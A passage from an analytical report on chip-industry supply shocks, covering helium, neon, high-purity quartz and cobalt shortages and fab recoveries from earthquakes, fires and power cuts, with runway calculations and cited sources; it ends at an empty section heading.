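Two forecasts did better. In April, Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026) predicted that chipmakers would outbid other industries and draw on reserves and recycling, and they largely did. A month earlier, TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®– The Iran War's Helium disconnect* had based its forecast on the industry's record in past disasters. That is a weaker basis, because an industry that has come through a few disasters could still fail in one that cuts supply more deeply.

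### How much Taiwan depended on Qatar

Estimates of Taiwan's dependence on Qatari helium differ by a factor of three. TrendForce, citing the Taiwanese outlet TechNews, put Qatar's share at about 30 percent, with another 30 percent from the United States and the rest from other countries and domestic sources. But Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, found that Qatar supplied nearly 88 percent of Taiwan's rare-gas imports in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier.

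The 88 percent is a share of all rare-gas imports, while the 30 percent is a share of the helium supply from all sources. These differences can't explain the whole gap. If Qatar and the United States each supplied 30 percent of Taiwan's helium, Qatar's share of helium imports could be no more than half. Counting other rare gases doesn't explain the rest of the gap either. If helium was the only rare gas Qatar sold to Taiwan, Qatar's share of helium imports must have been at least as high as its share of all rare-gas imports.

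The 88 percent figure is probably closer to where the gas physically came from, since governments record the origin of imports. The 30 percent figure may be based on the contracts of some large buyers, or may just be Qatar's share of the world market. An individual chipmaker's reliance on Qatar can also differ a lot from the national average, including in South Korea, which got 64.7 percent of its helium imports from Qatar in 2025.

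If the higher figure is right, Taiwan's fabs lost most of their usual supply and found another within months.

### The neon shocks of 2014 and 2022

The Soviet steel industry had built very large air separation plants, and Ukrainian companies later purified and sold the crude neon from steelworks in Russia and Ukraine. By 2014 they supplied more than half of the world's neon, by many estimates. Then Russia annexed Crimea and fighting began in eastern Ukraine. Deliveries became unreliable, and prices rose about sevenfold, according to a commonly quoted estimate.

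Fabs reacted by using less neon. The fluorine in an excimer laser slowly reacts with the chamber and contaminates the gas, so the laser regularly replaces some of its gas. Laser makers found ways to make these replacements less often. They also developed recycling systems that collect the used gas, remove the impurities, add back the missing ingredients and return it to the laser. Gas companies also invested in new sources, including a neon plant that Linde built in Texas.

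When Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the country's two leading neon purifiers, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, both stopped work. Estimates at the time put their combined share of the world's chip-grade neon at about half. Spot prices in parts of Asia rose more than tenfold. Companies in China and South Korea expanded production, and by October 2022 the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix was getting about 40 percent of its neon from a domestic supply chain that started at a steelworks.

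No major chipmaker is known to have halted production for lack of neon in either year. These market shares and prices are rough because much of the trade is under private contracts, but the 2022 loss was large enough to make this outcome impressive. Preparations made after 2014 and stocks built up before the invasion probably helped.

Lichtenberg reports that the Ukraine war led fabs to invest in recycling neon, and that helium is harder to save because it can almost never be recovered from some uses, such as leak detection. New sources of helium are also harder to find, because a new helium plant needs a gas field with enough helium to be worth extracting, while a large air separation plant can collect neon anywhere on Earth.

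### How to calculate a runway

The time a fab can keep going after losing a supplier depends on its stock, its consumption, how much it recycles and what still arrives. If these stay constant, the runway is

T = S / (D(1 − r) − s)

Here S is the stock at the start, D is gross use (the amount of gas that passes through the tools each week), r is the fraction of D that is recycled, and s is the amount that other suppliers still deliver each week. The fab needs D(1 − r) of fresh gas each week and must take D(1 − r) − s from stock. If s is at least as large as D(1 − r), the stock never runs out and the formula doesn't apply.

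Suppose a fab uses 100 units of helium a week, recycles 80 percent of it, still receives 10 units a week and has 80 in stock. It needs 20 fresh units a week, so it takes 10 from stock and can run for eight weeks. Without recycling, it would take 90 a week and run out in just over six days.

| Share recycled | Taken from stock each week | Runway |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 units | 0.9 weeks |
| 50% | 40 units | 2 weeks |
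| 80% | 10 units | 8 weeks |
| 85% | 5 units | 16 weeks |
| 90% | None | No limit |

The higher the recycling rate already is, the more time a further increase adds. Going from no recycling to 50 percent keeps the fab running for little more than an extra week, but going from 80 to 85 percent doubles how long it can run.

Actual recycling rates are uncertain. Hutcheson says that TSMC recovers 80 to 90 percent of its helium on site, while DW describes helium recycling as still in its infancy. Samsung has a system on some production lines that saves about 4.7 tonnes a year, and expects to reduce its helium use by 18.6 percent if it installs the system on all of them. TSMC may be far ahead of Samsung, or the TSMC figure may apply only to tools connected to recycling equipment. If equipment recovers 90 percent of the gas from tools that account for half of a fab's use, r for the whole fab is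 45 percent.

Helium stocks are just as hard to estimate. According to TrendForce, TSMC had over two months of helium on hand, and the South Korean memory makers had about six months. But Tom's Hardware reported that a consultant told The New York Times chipmakers can store only about six weeks' worth. SupplyChainBrain's *War Shortage of Helium Looms for Hi-Tech Manufacturers, Others* suggests that the longer figures include helium under contract that hadn't yet arrived. In the formula, such helium belongs in s, and counting it in S as well overstates the runway. Helium under contract from Qatar should be left out of both.

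The formula also helps explain how Taiwan's fabs kept running. If TSMC had 60 days of fresh helium in stock and lost 88 percent of its deliveries, the stock would have lasted 68 days. Production in Qatar stopped on 2 March, and shipments already at sea would have added a few weeks, so TSMC would have run out around the end of May or early June. It was still running at full strength in the third quarter, so in that case it must have received new supplies. If it lost only 30 percent of its deliveries, the same stock would have lasted 200 days, until mid-September or later, even without a new supplier. How much we can infer about rerouting therefore depends on which figure for Taiwan's dependence is right.

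### Losses in storage

Helium is unusually hard to stockpile because heat slowly leaks into any container of liquid helium. A transport container can hold its helium for 35 to 48 days, according to Chan. After that, so much of the liquid has turned to gas that valves must release gas to keep the pressure safe. The fab in the example, with its eight-week runway, would have used about 64 of its 80 units after 45 days. The remaining 16 would then start to escape unless the fab could capture them.

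For a store that loses a steady fraction λ of its contents each week, the runway becomes

T = (1/λ) × ln(1 + λS/N)

where ln is the natural logarithm and N is the amount the fab takes from stock each week, D(1 − r) − s. With a loss of 5 percent a week, the same fab would run for 6.7 weeks instead of eight. Losses matter most when N is small. If the fab recycled 85 percent of its helium, the same leak would reduce its runway from 16 weeks to under 12.

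Helium keeps much better as a compressed gas than as a liquid, but the gas takes up more space, and most storage sites can hold only a few days' to a week's production. Underground caverns can hold much more. Linde opened one at Beaumont, Texas, in July 2025 with a capacity of more than 85 million cubic metres, about two years' supply for all the world's chipmakers combined. Air Products, another large gas company, drew on its own cavern there to keep serving customers when Qatari deliveries fell.

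### How small the gas supply could be

None of these shocks cut off the whole chip industry's supply, so they are better evidence of how a shortage is shared out than of the minimum a fab needs. Chipmakers kept running partly because laboratories and other customers went without, and an industry reduced to the bare minimum might have no other customers to outbid.

A very small chip industry, however, would hardly need to outbid other buyers. If helium use fell in line with output, an industry 1 percent of today's size would need about 0.4 million cubic metres a year, which Qatar produced every two and a half days before the war. A full Beaumont cavern would supply that industry for 200 years, ignoring leaks. Small fabs probably use more helium per wafer, because they still have to cool and leak-test every kind of machine, but even at ten times the consumption, the cavern would last 20 years.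 Nobody has published how full the cavern is, and fabs would still need a plant to purify its helium.

The minimum for helium therefore depends more on working sites than on the amount of gas. With a full cavern, a small industry would need pumps, a purification plant, suitable containers and transport to the fab. Without one, it would need a gas field, wells and a separation plant, even if it had no other use for the natural gas. Intel and Micron rely mainly on American helium, so the supply route doesn't have to cross an ocean.

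Neon is harder to supply because there is no comparable reserve. A small industry would have to keep a large air separation plant running, or at least restart one from time to time, and purify the neon it collected. It would need oxygen and nitrogen anyway, so the same plant could supply all three. Good recycling would reduce how much neon it had to produce, but recycling equipment also needs power, replacement parts and technicians.

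People handled much of the response to the 2026 shortage. Purchasing managers found new suppliers, gas companies decided which customers to supply first, and drivers and ships' crews moved containers along new routes. Few of these people worked in a fab, and there is no published count of them. Most had years of experience with a functioning market and could call on suppliers they already knew. A small industry with one source and one fab would need far fewer of these people, but it would have no other supplier if that source failed.

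## Interrupted supplies of high-purity quartz and cobalt

Most of the quartz that wafer makers depend on comes from one town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina, whereas several countries produce helium and neon. A hurricane stopped operations at both mining companies there in September 2024. Cobalt comes mainly from the Democratic Republic of Congo, which stopped exporting it for nearly eight months in 2025 and stopped again on 30 November 2026.

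### A new crucible for each crystal

Wafer makers melt silicon in crucibles made of much purer quartz than smelters need. The American Ceramic Society's *Strategic silica sourcing* explains that at over 1,400 °C, impurities in a crucible would leach into the melt. The US Geological Survey summary *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* (Goodin, 2026) defines high-purity quartz as natural quartz with less than 100 parts per million of impurities. Quartz from Spruce Pine has less than 10. Buyers also set limits for individual elements, because some do more harm than others.

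Each crucible is used once. TOQUARTZ, which sells quartz products, puts the furnace time for one ingot at 40 to 120 hours. If that figure is right, a furnace running continuously would need a new crucible every two to five days.

Some oxygen dissolves out of the crucible's walls into the silicon, but the rest of the crucible doesn't become part of the chip. TOQUARTZ gives the acceptable range as roughly 10 to 18 oxygen atoms per million atoms of crystal, which is at least 5,000 times the limit on foreign atoms in the polysilicon that went into the crucible. Wafer makers can tolerate that much oxygen, but even a trace of iron changes how the silicon behaves electrically.

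Chipmakers probably need only a small part of the world's high-purity quartz. Suppose a crucible weighs 60 kg and produces enough crystal for 1,000 wafers. TSMC's annual capacity of 17 million wafers would then use 17,000 crucibles, or about 1,000 tonnes of quartz. Goodin estimates US output in 2025 at 100,000 tonnes, rounded to the nearest 100,000. Much of that output may not be good enough for crucibles, and other chipmakers need wafers too. But solar cell makers also grow silicon crystals in quartz crucibles and appear to use far more of them than chipmakers do.

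Spruce Pine's share of the market is uncertain. The American Ceramic Society estimates that it supplies roughly 70 to 90 percent of the quartz for crucibles. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimated that it supplies more than 80 percent of all commercial high-purity quartz, according to Mining Weekly's *North Carolina quartz mine owner says Helene damage was minimal*. But CRU's *How has HPQ demand and supply emerged as a hot topic* attributes about 85 percent of 2023 shipments to three producers, including the Chinese company Pacific Quartz, so the share of the two in Spruce Pine would be smaller. The US Geological Survey has no world production figure against which to check these estimates.

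### Two weeks without Spruce Pine

The two companies are Belgian-owned Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, a joint venture of French and Norwegian firms. Both stopped work on 26 September 2024 as Hurricane Helene approached. Nathaniel Horwitz, a reporter who visited on 2 October, found both quarries idle and the town almost entirely without power, water or telephones (*We've Got a Lot of People Killed Here*). Floods had cut the railway in many places, and staff were clearing roads and handing out fuel and food. Horwitz doubted that production could resume quickly. An investment fund affiliated with his publisher held shares in three materials companies because of the reporting, so it may have stood to gain from a shortage.

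Sibelco's plants had only minor damage and its finished stock was unharmed, according to the company's *Progress with Spruce Pine Recovery Activities*, and the main obstacle to restarting was electricity. On 10 October, 14 days after the halt, Sibelco announced that production and shipments had restarted and were building up to full capacity. The Quartz Corp also restarted gradually and expected to need some weeks to return to normal, with up to a quarter of its workforce still helping the local community.

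Water records offer a rough check on Sibelco's account. The North Carolina Division of Water Resources' *2024 Annual Water Use Report* for the company's Schoolhouse mine shows no withdrawals on three days in September and nine in October. The mine took about 21 million gallons (79 million litres) in October, compared with 36 million in both August and November. If water use follows production, production was back to its August level by November. The two don't match exactly, though, because the *2024 Annual Water Use Report* for Sibelco's Crystal refinery shows withdrawals on every day of September, including the days after the company halted operations.

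The Quartz Corp (2024) said it had stored partly processed quartz in Norway, where it does the final purification. It also held finished products, and was relying on further stocks along the supply chain to prevent any critical shortage. It gave no quantities, but if a crucible lasts 40 to 120 hours, a furnace would use between three and eight during the 14-day closure. A wafer maker with that many in stock for each furnace could have kept running throughout without a delivery.

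No known wafer shortage followed. A longer closure would have strained supply much more, and this one came at a good time for buyers because solar companies' demand for quartz had begun to fall in mid-2024. Sibelco said that in 2025 its quartz business was still recovering from the hurricane, but it also blamed weak sales on tariff negotiations between the United States and China.

### A few hundred people

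The workforce that produces this quartz is small, although the evidence for its size is indirect. In 2026 The Quartz Corp closed one of its plants in Spruce Pine indefinitely and cut 20 to 30 jobs, according to the company's *Restructuring U.S*. Another plant, near Micaville, stayed open (Kay, in *The Quartz Corporation closes plant at Altapass*). Sibelco's *Spruce Pine* lists four local sites, two that mine and separate minerals and two that produce the high-purity quartz. If the two companies have six or seven working sites with 30 to 100 people at each, they employ 180 to 700 people.

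A calculation based on revenue gives a similar result. Kay cites an estimate of $70.9 million for The Quartz Corp's annual revenue. If each employee brings in $200,000 to $400,000, the company has about 180 to 350 employees. Both calculations are guesses, but Spruce Pine had only about 2,000 residents before the hurricane, so a workforce in the thousands is unlikely even if many staff live elsewhere in the area.

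On these estimates, a few hundred people mine and process most of the crucible quartz for an industry that sold $791 billion of chips in 2025. The restart in October 2024 also depended on the crews who repaired power lines and a substation, and a factory must make the quartz into crucibles before a wafer maker can use it.

The plant closed because of losses in the solar industry, not because chipmakers wanted less quartz. Solar customers therefore pay for much of the mining and processing that chipmakers rely on. Sibelco (2026) reported that solar demand was still weak in the first half of the year. Without a solar industry, the chip industry would have to keep a mine open on a small fraction of the mine's present sales, or find quartz another way.

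### What could replace Spruce Pine

Goodin writes that most uses of high-purity quartz have no economic substitute, but accepts that cultured quartz, which manufacturers can grow in pressure vessels, could do the job. Cultured quartz costs about $200 a kilogram, while natural high-purity quartz costs at most $12.

Solar companies could hardly afford that, but chipmakers could. A 60 kg crucible would take $12,000 of cultured quartz, or $12 for each of the 1,000 wafers made with it. TSMC earns about NT$260,000 (roughly $8,000) per wafer. Producing enough cultured quartz would be harder. The United States imported only about 70 tonnes in 2025, and TSMC's wafers would need 1,000 tonnes. Growers would also have to show that crucibles made from it work. They would still need a mine, though a much less unusual one, because their usual raw material is a lower grade of natural quartz, mostly from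 Brazil and Madagascar.

Two other methods need no mined high-purity quartz. Chemical companies can make very pure silica from purified silicon compounds, and some crucibles for chip silicon already have an inner layer of it. Crystal growers can also avoid the crucible with the float-zone method, in which a heating coil moves along a silicon rod and melts a narrow band of it at a time. Commercial float-zone wafers are at most 200 mm in diameter, so fabs that use 300 mm wafers could not switch without replacing most of their machines.

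China takes about 70 percent of the world's imports of high-purity quartz, according to China Daily (2025), and has been looking for its own natural deposits. In April 2025, its Ministry of Natural Resources announced reserves of more than 35 million tonnes in Henan and Xinjiang. In June 2026, *Tibet quartz discovery boosts China’s self-sufficiency push for hi-tech materials* (Bela, 2026) reported another find in Tibet.

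| Deposit | Reported purity | Impurities, parts per million |
|---|---|---|
| Spruce Pine | Over 99.999% | Under 10 |
| Henan and Xinjiang, first tests | 99.995–99.998% | 20–50 |
| Altay, Xinjiang, after physical treatment | Up to 99.998% | 20 or more |
| Renli, Hunan, untreated | 99.982% | About 180 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because the Renli figure comes from raw mineral samples. According to *Resource evaluation of high-purity quartz raw material minerals in Renli deposit*, better processing should raise the purity to at least 99.998 percent. Chemical treatment might also improve the quartz from Altay.

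Altay is the furthest along. In August 2026, Science and Technology Daily's *2026高纯石英产业链发展大会在新疆阿勒泰举办* (2026) reported a successful trial of growing a silicon crystal in crucibles made from Altay quartz. The production line was still being validated. The newspaper gave no measurements and didn't specify whether the crystal was for solar cells or chips. Silicon for chips is the harder test, so Altay can't yet count as a replacement for Spruce Pine.

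A small chip industry would have more options for its quartz supply than today's does. Making 1 percent of TSMC's wafers would take about 170 crucibles, or 10 tonnes of quartz, a year. Using cultured quartz would cost about $2 million a year. Quartz, unlike liquid helium, can be stored indefinitely, so a stockpile of 1,000 tonnes would last a century.

### A fraction of a gram of cobalt

Cobalt becomes part of the chip, in very thin films. The copper wires that carry signals between transistors lie in narrow trenches. In many advanced processes, a cobalt liner inside each trench helps the copper fill it without gaps, and a cobalt cap on top of the wire slows the drift of copper atoms when current flows. Some chipmakers have also used cobalt for contacts, the tiny plugs that join transistors to the first layer of wires.

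The mass of a film is its density times its area times its thickness:

m = ρAt

Cobalt's density ρ is 8.9 grams per cubic centimetre and a 300 mm wafer's area A is 707 square centimetres, so a one-nanometre layer of cobalt over the whole wafer weighs 0.63 milligrams. The thicknesses below are assumed values, set deliberately high, for a chip with 15 layers of wiring.

| Use | Assumption | Equivalent thickness | Mass per wafer |
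|---|---|---|---|
| Liners | 3 nm in each layer, tripled to cover the trench walls | 135 nm | 85 mg |
| Caps | 2 nm in each layer, over the whole wafer | 30 nm | 19 mg |
| Contacts | One 100 nm film, before polishing | 100 nm | 63 mg |
| Total | | 265 nm | 167 mg |

If every wafer TSMC can make in a year contained this much cobalt, the total would be about 2.8 tonnes. Deposition tools waste some of the metal, and if only a tenth reached the wafer, TSMC would have to buy 28 tonnes. The true figure should be lower because many processes use no cobalt.

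*Cobalt* (Ewing, 2026), another US Geological Survey summary, reports that mines produced about 310,000 tonnes of cobalt in 2025. The Cobalt Institute's *Cobalt Market Report 2025* (2026) gives 270,000 tonnes. By either figure, 28 tonnes is about one part in 10,000 of the total. Lithium-ion batteries are the largest use of cobalt, and battery makers can reduce their demand by making more batteries based on iron and phosphorus, which need no cobalt and already have a large share of the Chinese market.

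The chip industry probably depends on more cobalt outside the chip than inside it. In the United States, 51 percent of cobalt consumption goes into superalloys, mainly for aircraft engines, and 9 percent, about 720 tonnes a year, goes into hard carbides for cutting tools and wear-resistant parts. The amount used in carbides is 25 times the generous estimate for TSMC's wafers. Toolmakers need only a little of it, but they would need some as long as they cut metal parts for new machines.

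### Congo's export controls

Congo mined 73 percent of the world's cobalt in 2025 and Indonesia 14 percent. On 22 February that year, with prices low, Congo suspended all cobalt exports for four months. It extended the suspension twice, to 15 October, according to the IEA's *Temporary suspension of cobalt export from the Democratic Republic of Congo*. Mines kept working, so cobalt piled up inside the country.

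The export quotas that followed allowed 18,125 tonnes for the rest of 2025 and up to 96,600 tonnes in each of the next two years, less than half of what Congo mines. At the end of June 2026, the regulator took back companies' unused export rights and assigned them to a state-controlled entity (Reuters, *Congo withdraws unused cobalt export quotas*, 2026). Exports in the first nine months of 2026 came to 61,441 tonnes, down from more than 145,000 in the same months of 2024, according to MiningMX's *DRC to reinstate cobalt export ban to counter price collapse* (2026).

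The price of cobalt hydroxide, Congo's main export, more than quadrupled and then almost halved from its peak in April 2026. Congo's regulator blamed falling consumption and rising stocks, and suspended exports again from 30 November, with a review due after four months. The new ban covers all producers, from industrial mines to people digging by hand, according to ABC News' *World's biggest producer Congo suspends export of cobalt critical for batteries* (2026).

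Neither ABC News nor MiningMX mentions any effect on chipmakers. Two news reports can't rule one out, but the quantities make a shortage of raw cobalt at fabs very unlikely. Mines outside Congo produced about 80,000 tonnes in 2025, nearly 3,000 times the estimate for TSMC. A higher price would hardly matter either. At the 2025 US price of $21 a pound, the 1.7 grams that TSMC would have to buy for each wafer cost about 8 cents. If the price quadrupled, each wafer would cost 23 cents more, though the purified forms of cobalt that fabs buy cost much more than ordinary metal.

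### Mines and purification plants

Congo's share of mined cobalt is close to Spruce Pine's share of crucible quartz, but losing Spruce Pine for a year would threaten chipmakers far more. Refiners can use cobalt from many mines because refining removes most of the differences between ores. Fabs then buy the cobalt as very pure metal or as compounds that a deposition tool can turn into a film. Losing a plant that makes these products would probably affect a fab sooner than losing Congo's mines.

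CRU's analysts think scarce ore limits the supply of high-purity quartz more than a lack of processing plants does, because few known deposits compare with Spruce Pine's. Some impurities sit inside the quartz crystals, where washing and acid can't easily reach them, so a better plant only partly makes up for worse ore. Common quartz could replace ore like Spruce Pine's only through another process, such as growing new crystals or making silica chemically.

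Whether the mine or the purification plant matters more also depends on how long the interruption lasts. The Quartz Corp's plant in Norway had its own store of feedstock and could run for a while without the mine. Sibelco's refineries were near its mines and lost power in the same storm. Over a few weeks, a working plant with a full store is more useful than a working mine. Over several years, today's industry needs both, but a very small industry could use a stockpile and leave the mine shut. It would still need people who can purify the quartz and fuse it into a new crucible for every crystal.

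## Recovery from earthquakes, fires and power cuts

The quartz plants at Spruce Pine came through the hurricane with little damage and mostly had to wait for electricity. Some fabs have fared worse. Since 2011, earthquakes, a fire and power failures have stopped fabs in Japan, Taiwan and Texas for between a few days and several months. At the worst-hit plant, more than 2,000 people a day came from other companies to help with repairs.

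### Earthquakes that left the power on

A fab can recover from an earthquake within days if it keeps power and its cleanrooms stay intact. When a strong earthquake shook Taiwan in April 2024, TSMC's fabs had no power cuts or structural damage, and their EUV machines were undamaged. More than 70 percent of the company's tools were working again within 10 hours, and all of them by the end of the third day, according to a company statement carried by TrendForce. Lithography machines took longer than other tools because TSMC had to work with their suppliers to recalibrate them, according to industry insiders quoted in Wccftech's *TSMC Keeps 2024 Revenue Guidance Unchanged After Taiwan Earthquake*.

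A weaker earthquake in January 2025 caused larger losses. TSMC recorded about NT$5.3 billion after insurance in its annual report, compared with NT$3 billion for the 2024 earthquake. TSMC again had no structural damage and kept its power and water, but it had to scrap some of the wafers in process (TSMC monthly revenue report, 2025). TrendForce's *TSMC Expects Q1 Revenue at Lower End of Guidance due to Earthquake* (2025) reports that normal production resumed within a few days. TrendForce also relayed estimates from supply-chain sources in the Taiwanese press that Fab 14, an older site, lost more than 30,000 wafers and that the earthquake affected about half of its machines. These outside estimates fit the general pattern that machines recover within days but many of the wafers inside them are lost.

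### Thirteen minutes at Yokkaichi

On 15 June 2019 the power failed for 13 minutes at Yokkaichi in Japan, where Toshiba Memory and the American company Western Digital jointly ran five flash memory fabs. The cut affected all five, and some had still not returned to normal two weeks later (TrendForce, *Toshiba Recovering Slower Than Expected from the Power Outage*, 2019). Western Digital expected to lose about 6 exabytes (6 billion gigabytes) of memory, roughly half its quarterly supply (Shilov, *Toshiba & WD NAND Production Hit By Power Outage*, 2019). Nearly all the production lines were running again by the end of July, and the damage cost Western Digital up to $339 million (Shilov, *Western Digital*, 2019).

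Half a quarter's supply takes six and a half weeks to produce, about 5,000 times as long as the power cut lasted. This figure covers only Western Digital's share of the loss, because Toshiba didn't disclose its own.

Part of the explanation is the number of wafers inside a fab at any moment, which is

W = R × t

where R is the number of wafers the fab starts each month and t is the number of months each one takes. A fab that starts 40,000 wafers a month and spends three months on each has 120,000 in process. Most of them are waiting in sealed pods and should survive a short power cut. The wafers inside machines are at much greater risk. A furnace starts to cool, so the film growing on its wafers ends up too thin. An etching tool's plasma goes out halfway through a layer. Vacuum pumps stop, and gas flowing back into a chamber can carry particles onto the wafer. In a chemical bath, a wafer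 may sit in acid for too long because the robot that should lift it out has stopped.

Engineers often can't resume a wafer's interrupted step because they don't know exactly how much of it was finished. Other wafers spoil later, while they wait for machines that are still down. The rest of the loss is production that never started. Western Digital's press release, in StorageNewsletter's *Power Outage Impacted Yokkaichi Fab Flash Operations of Western Digital/Toshiba* (2019), mentions damage to facilities and process tools, so the fabs needed repairs before they could return to full output.

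### Restarting a cold fab

A longer power failure also lets the building go cold. In February 2021 a winter storm left Texas short of electricity, and the chipmaker NXP had hours' notice before it lost power at its two fabs in Austin. Supplies of natural gas and water then fell sharply. NXP evacuated almost everyone, for the first time in more than 30 years there. About 20 people stayed at each site, many sleeping on cots. Backup generators ran the safety systems and kept the tanks of chemicals and gases stable.

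Those 40 people were about 1 percent of NXP's roughly 4,000 employees in Austin. During the planned strike of 2026, Samsung wanted about 9 percent of its chip staff on duty each day. But Samsung's crew was meant to keep machines and wafers usable, while NXP's only had to keep two shut-down buildings safe. A fab needs very few people while it is shut down but many more when it restarts.

Even a planned shutdown at NXP takes a week, and restarting takes two more. This time, copper pipes burst and wrecked the coils in the air handlers, which NXP had expected to last as long as the building. Workers had to cut through the roof and use a crane to lift out units weighing 1,000 pounds (about 450 kg).

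Power, gas and water returned to NXP's fabs in late February. Staff then spent several days restoring the safety systems, heating and cooling, and testing the air for gas. More employees returned to the cleanrooms on 27 February, but they couldn't test the machines, just under 1,000 in each fab, until they had confirmed it was safe. Powering up the machines takes many days, and getting them ready for production takes several more. In mid-March, a month after the shutdown, NXP was still validating the safety of its buildings.

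When a cleanroom's fans stop, dust settles, and temperature and humidity drift. Vacuum chambers that have filled with air take up moisture, which the pumps need time to remove. Heating and cooling can also shift parts that technicians had aligned to within a tiny fraction of a millimetre. Engineers must therefore run test wafers through each machine and measure particles, film thickness and line widths. The final test is whether finished chips work, which may take weeks or months to find out.

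In normal running, technicians repair a few machines at a time and can compare the results from those machines with results from machines that still work. After a cold restart, every machine is suspect. If two people needed two days to check each one, 1,000 machines would take 4,000 person-days, which is 40 days for 100 technicians or 10 days for 400. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a small crew could restart a fab given enough time.

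Samsung's fab in Austin took over a month to return to full capacity after a storm led to power and water cuts, according to DCD's *Samsung foundry Texas shutdown cost $360m, Pyeongtaek fab expansion coming soon*. The shutdown affected about 71,000 wafers and cost 300 to 400 billion won ($270 million to $360 million). A Samsung executive quoted in ChannelNews' *Texas Power and Water Outages Cost Samsung Over $347 Million* said the utilities had announced the cuts beforehand, so the company had time to prepare. The campus normally had roughly 3,000 Samsung employees and thousands of contractors, according to a press report in lecture slides by Baas, of the University of California, Davis. Many of the people who maintain the site therefore worked for other companies before the storm.

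### Two recoveries at Naka

The best figures on repair crews come from Naka, northeast of Tokyo, where the Japanese chipmaker Renesas has a 200 mm and a 300 mm wafer fab. The magnitude 9.0 earthquake of 11 March 2011 brought down walls and ceilings in both fabs and wholly or partly destroyed hundreds of machines, according to *Implications of the Tohoku Earthquake for Toyota's coordination mechanism* (Matsuo, 2015). Ten days later, Renesas expected to restart mass production in September.

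Carmakers, electronics companies, equipment makers and builders sent help to the Renesas plant, and at the peak more than 2,500 outsiders a day worked there around the clock. Renesas restarted the 200 mm line on 1 June, 82 days after the earthquake, and the 300 mm line on 6 June. By September the plant had reached 90 percent of its original capacity, according to Design News' *Renesas Recounts Japan Earthquake Recovery* (2011).

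A retired Toyota production expert who led the carmaker's part of the effort described the work anonymously in The Truth About Cars' *Inside The Industry* (2013). Crews restored the power lines within three days. They sent 150 chemical pumps back to their makers, who returned them rebuilt ten days later. About 1,700 pieces of equipment needed repair, reinstallation or alignment. Many came from abroad and their technicians had gone home, so Japan's trade ministry helped find those technicians. He also claimed that Naka reached full production in August, which conflicts with the figure of 90 percent in September, so his timings may be a little optimistic.

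Renesas got replacement parts from an industry that was still functioning. In SST's *Renesas* (2011), Ali Sebt, head of operations at the company's American arm, said that Renesas borrowed spares from operations in the United States and elsewhere, and that some of its suppliers' other customers gave up their place in the queue for equipment. Sebt said 80,000 people worldwide helped with the recovery, and the Toyota expert said nearly 100,000. Neither explained who was included, so the daily count at Naka is a much better measure of the labour needed for the repair.

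Renesas did not give Naka's normal headcount in its reports on the recovery. If the plant employed about as many people as McKinsey's typical fab (2,050 to 2,550), the number of outside helpers on the busiest day roughly equalled its entire workforce. The helpers would probably have outnumbered the employees normally on site each day, since shift workers have days off.

The second recovery followed a fire on 19 March 2021, which started in a plating machine in the 300 mm fab. It burned about 600 square metres (5 percent of the first-floor cleanroom) and 11 machines (about 2 percent of the building's total). It also damaged the pure water supply and air conditioning, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 3* (2021). The whole fab had to stop, including the undamaged second floor, because wafers need machines on both floors.

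Investigators later found 12 more affected machines, bringing the total to 23. About three-quarters of the wafers in process were undamaged (Renesas' *UPDATE 4* (2021)). Cleaners removed soot from the floors, walls and ceiling spaces, and crews replaced the air filters. The cleanroom reopened on 9 April with help from up to 1,600 outsiders a day, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 5* (2021).

| Days after the fire | Capacity | What had happened |
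|---|---|---|
| 21 | None | The cleanroom reopened |
| 29 | Just under 10% | Production restarted |
| 73 | 88% | The last replacement machine had arrived |
| 97 | 100% | All the necessary machines were running |

Renesas' *UPDATE 6* (2021) gives the restart figure, *UPDATE 9* (2021) the 88 percent figure, and *UPDATE 10* (2021) the date of full recovery. If capacity rose steadily between these dates, the fab lost about 50 days of full output to the fire.

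The fire damaged far less of Naka than the earthquake had, yet the peak number of helpers was almost two-thirds as high. Renesas was in a hurry because chips were scarce worldwide in 2021, and a slower repair might have needed fewer people. Still, soot from one burning machine can reach every part of a cleanroom, so the amount of cleaning depends more on the size of the room than on the size of the fire.

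### Waiting for parts

Extra workers can't shorten every delay. Renesas had hoped to restore full capacity by the end of May 2021, but the last replacement machine, a wafer polisher, arrived only on 27 May and then took weeks to start up.

Toshiba (2025), a guide to the company's disaster planning, describes similar delays after three earthquakes. In 2011 its fab in Iwate took 80 days to return to its previous operating rate, and the company abandoned an old production line for small wafers there. The fab in Oita took 36 days in 2022. Its power and other services were back within a day and most machines within two weeks, but the company had to wait for quartz parts for its furnaces. Other Toshiba sites supplied many of these parts, but staff still spent a lot of time checking each one's detailed specifications. Toshiba has since stocked more spares and built a shared database of them.

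Toshiba's fab in Kaga took 35 days to recover after the earthquake of 1 January 2024. Repairing the exhaust ducts, which carry away hazardous fumes, took the first 21 days. Toshiba had trouble finding duct workers over the New Year holiday, and those who came had to work in cramped spaces without enough scaffolding or lighting. Contractors and other Toshiba sites sent engineers who had dealt with earthquakes before. A repair reserve therefore needs people who can build scaffolding and fit ducts as well as people who understand chipmaking tools.

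### When one plant supplies the world

Before the 2011 earthquake, the 200 mm fab at Naka made about 20 percent of the world's automotive microcontrollers, the small processors that control engines, brakes and other systems. Toyota bought electronic systems from several companies to spread its risk, but Matsuo found that all of them bought the same microcontrollers from Naka. Toyota's car production in Japan was 78 percent lower in April 2011 than a year earlier. Missing microcontrollers were only one cause of the drop, since Toyota had initially identified 500 parts that would be hard to get.

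Renesas moved some production to its other fabs and to outside foundries. It chose a GlobalFoundries plant in Singapore partly because Hitachi had once owned both that plant and Naka, and some Renesas engineers knew it could do the work. Fabs with different corporate histories had developed different processes and know-how, so one fab couldn't easily take over another's product even if both used the same wafer size and line width. In June, other sites were replacing only 10 percent of Naka's lost capacity, though Renesas expected them to replace 50 percent by October. Carmakers also certify individual production lines, which may have slowed the recovery further. According to Sebt, stocks of unsold chips softened the shortage until about May.

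An accident at a materials plant can affect prices in the same way. In July 1993 an explosion at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, Japan, cut off, by common estimates, more than half of the world's supply of a resin used in chip packaging. Memory chip prices jumped within weeks as buyers rushed to secure supplies. Existing stocks and other resin makers then covered most of the gap, so the price rise is better evidence of buyers' reaction than of lost chip production.

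### A reserve for repairs

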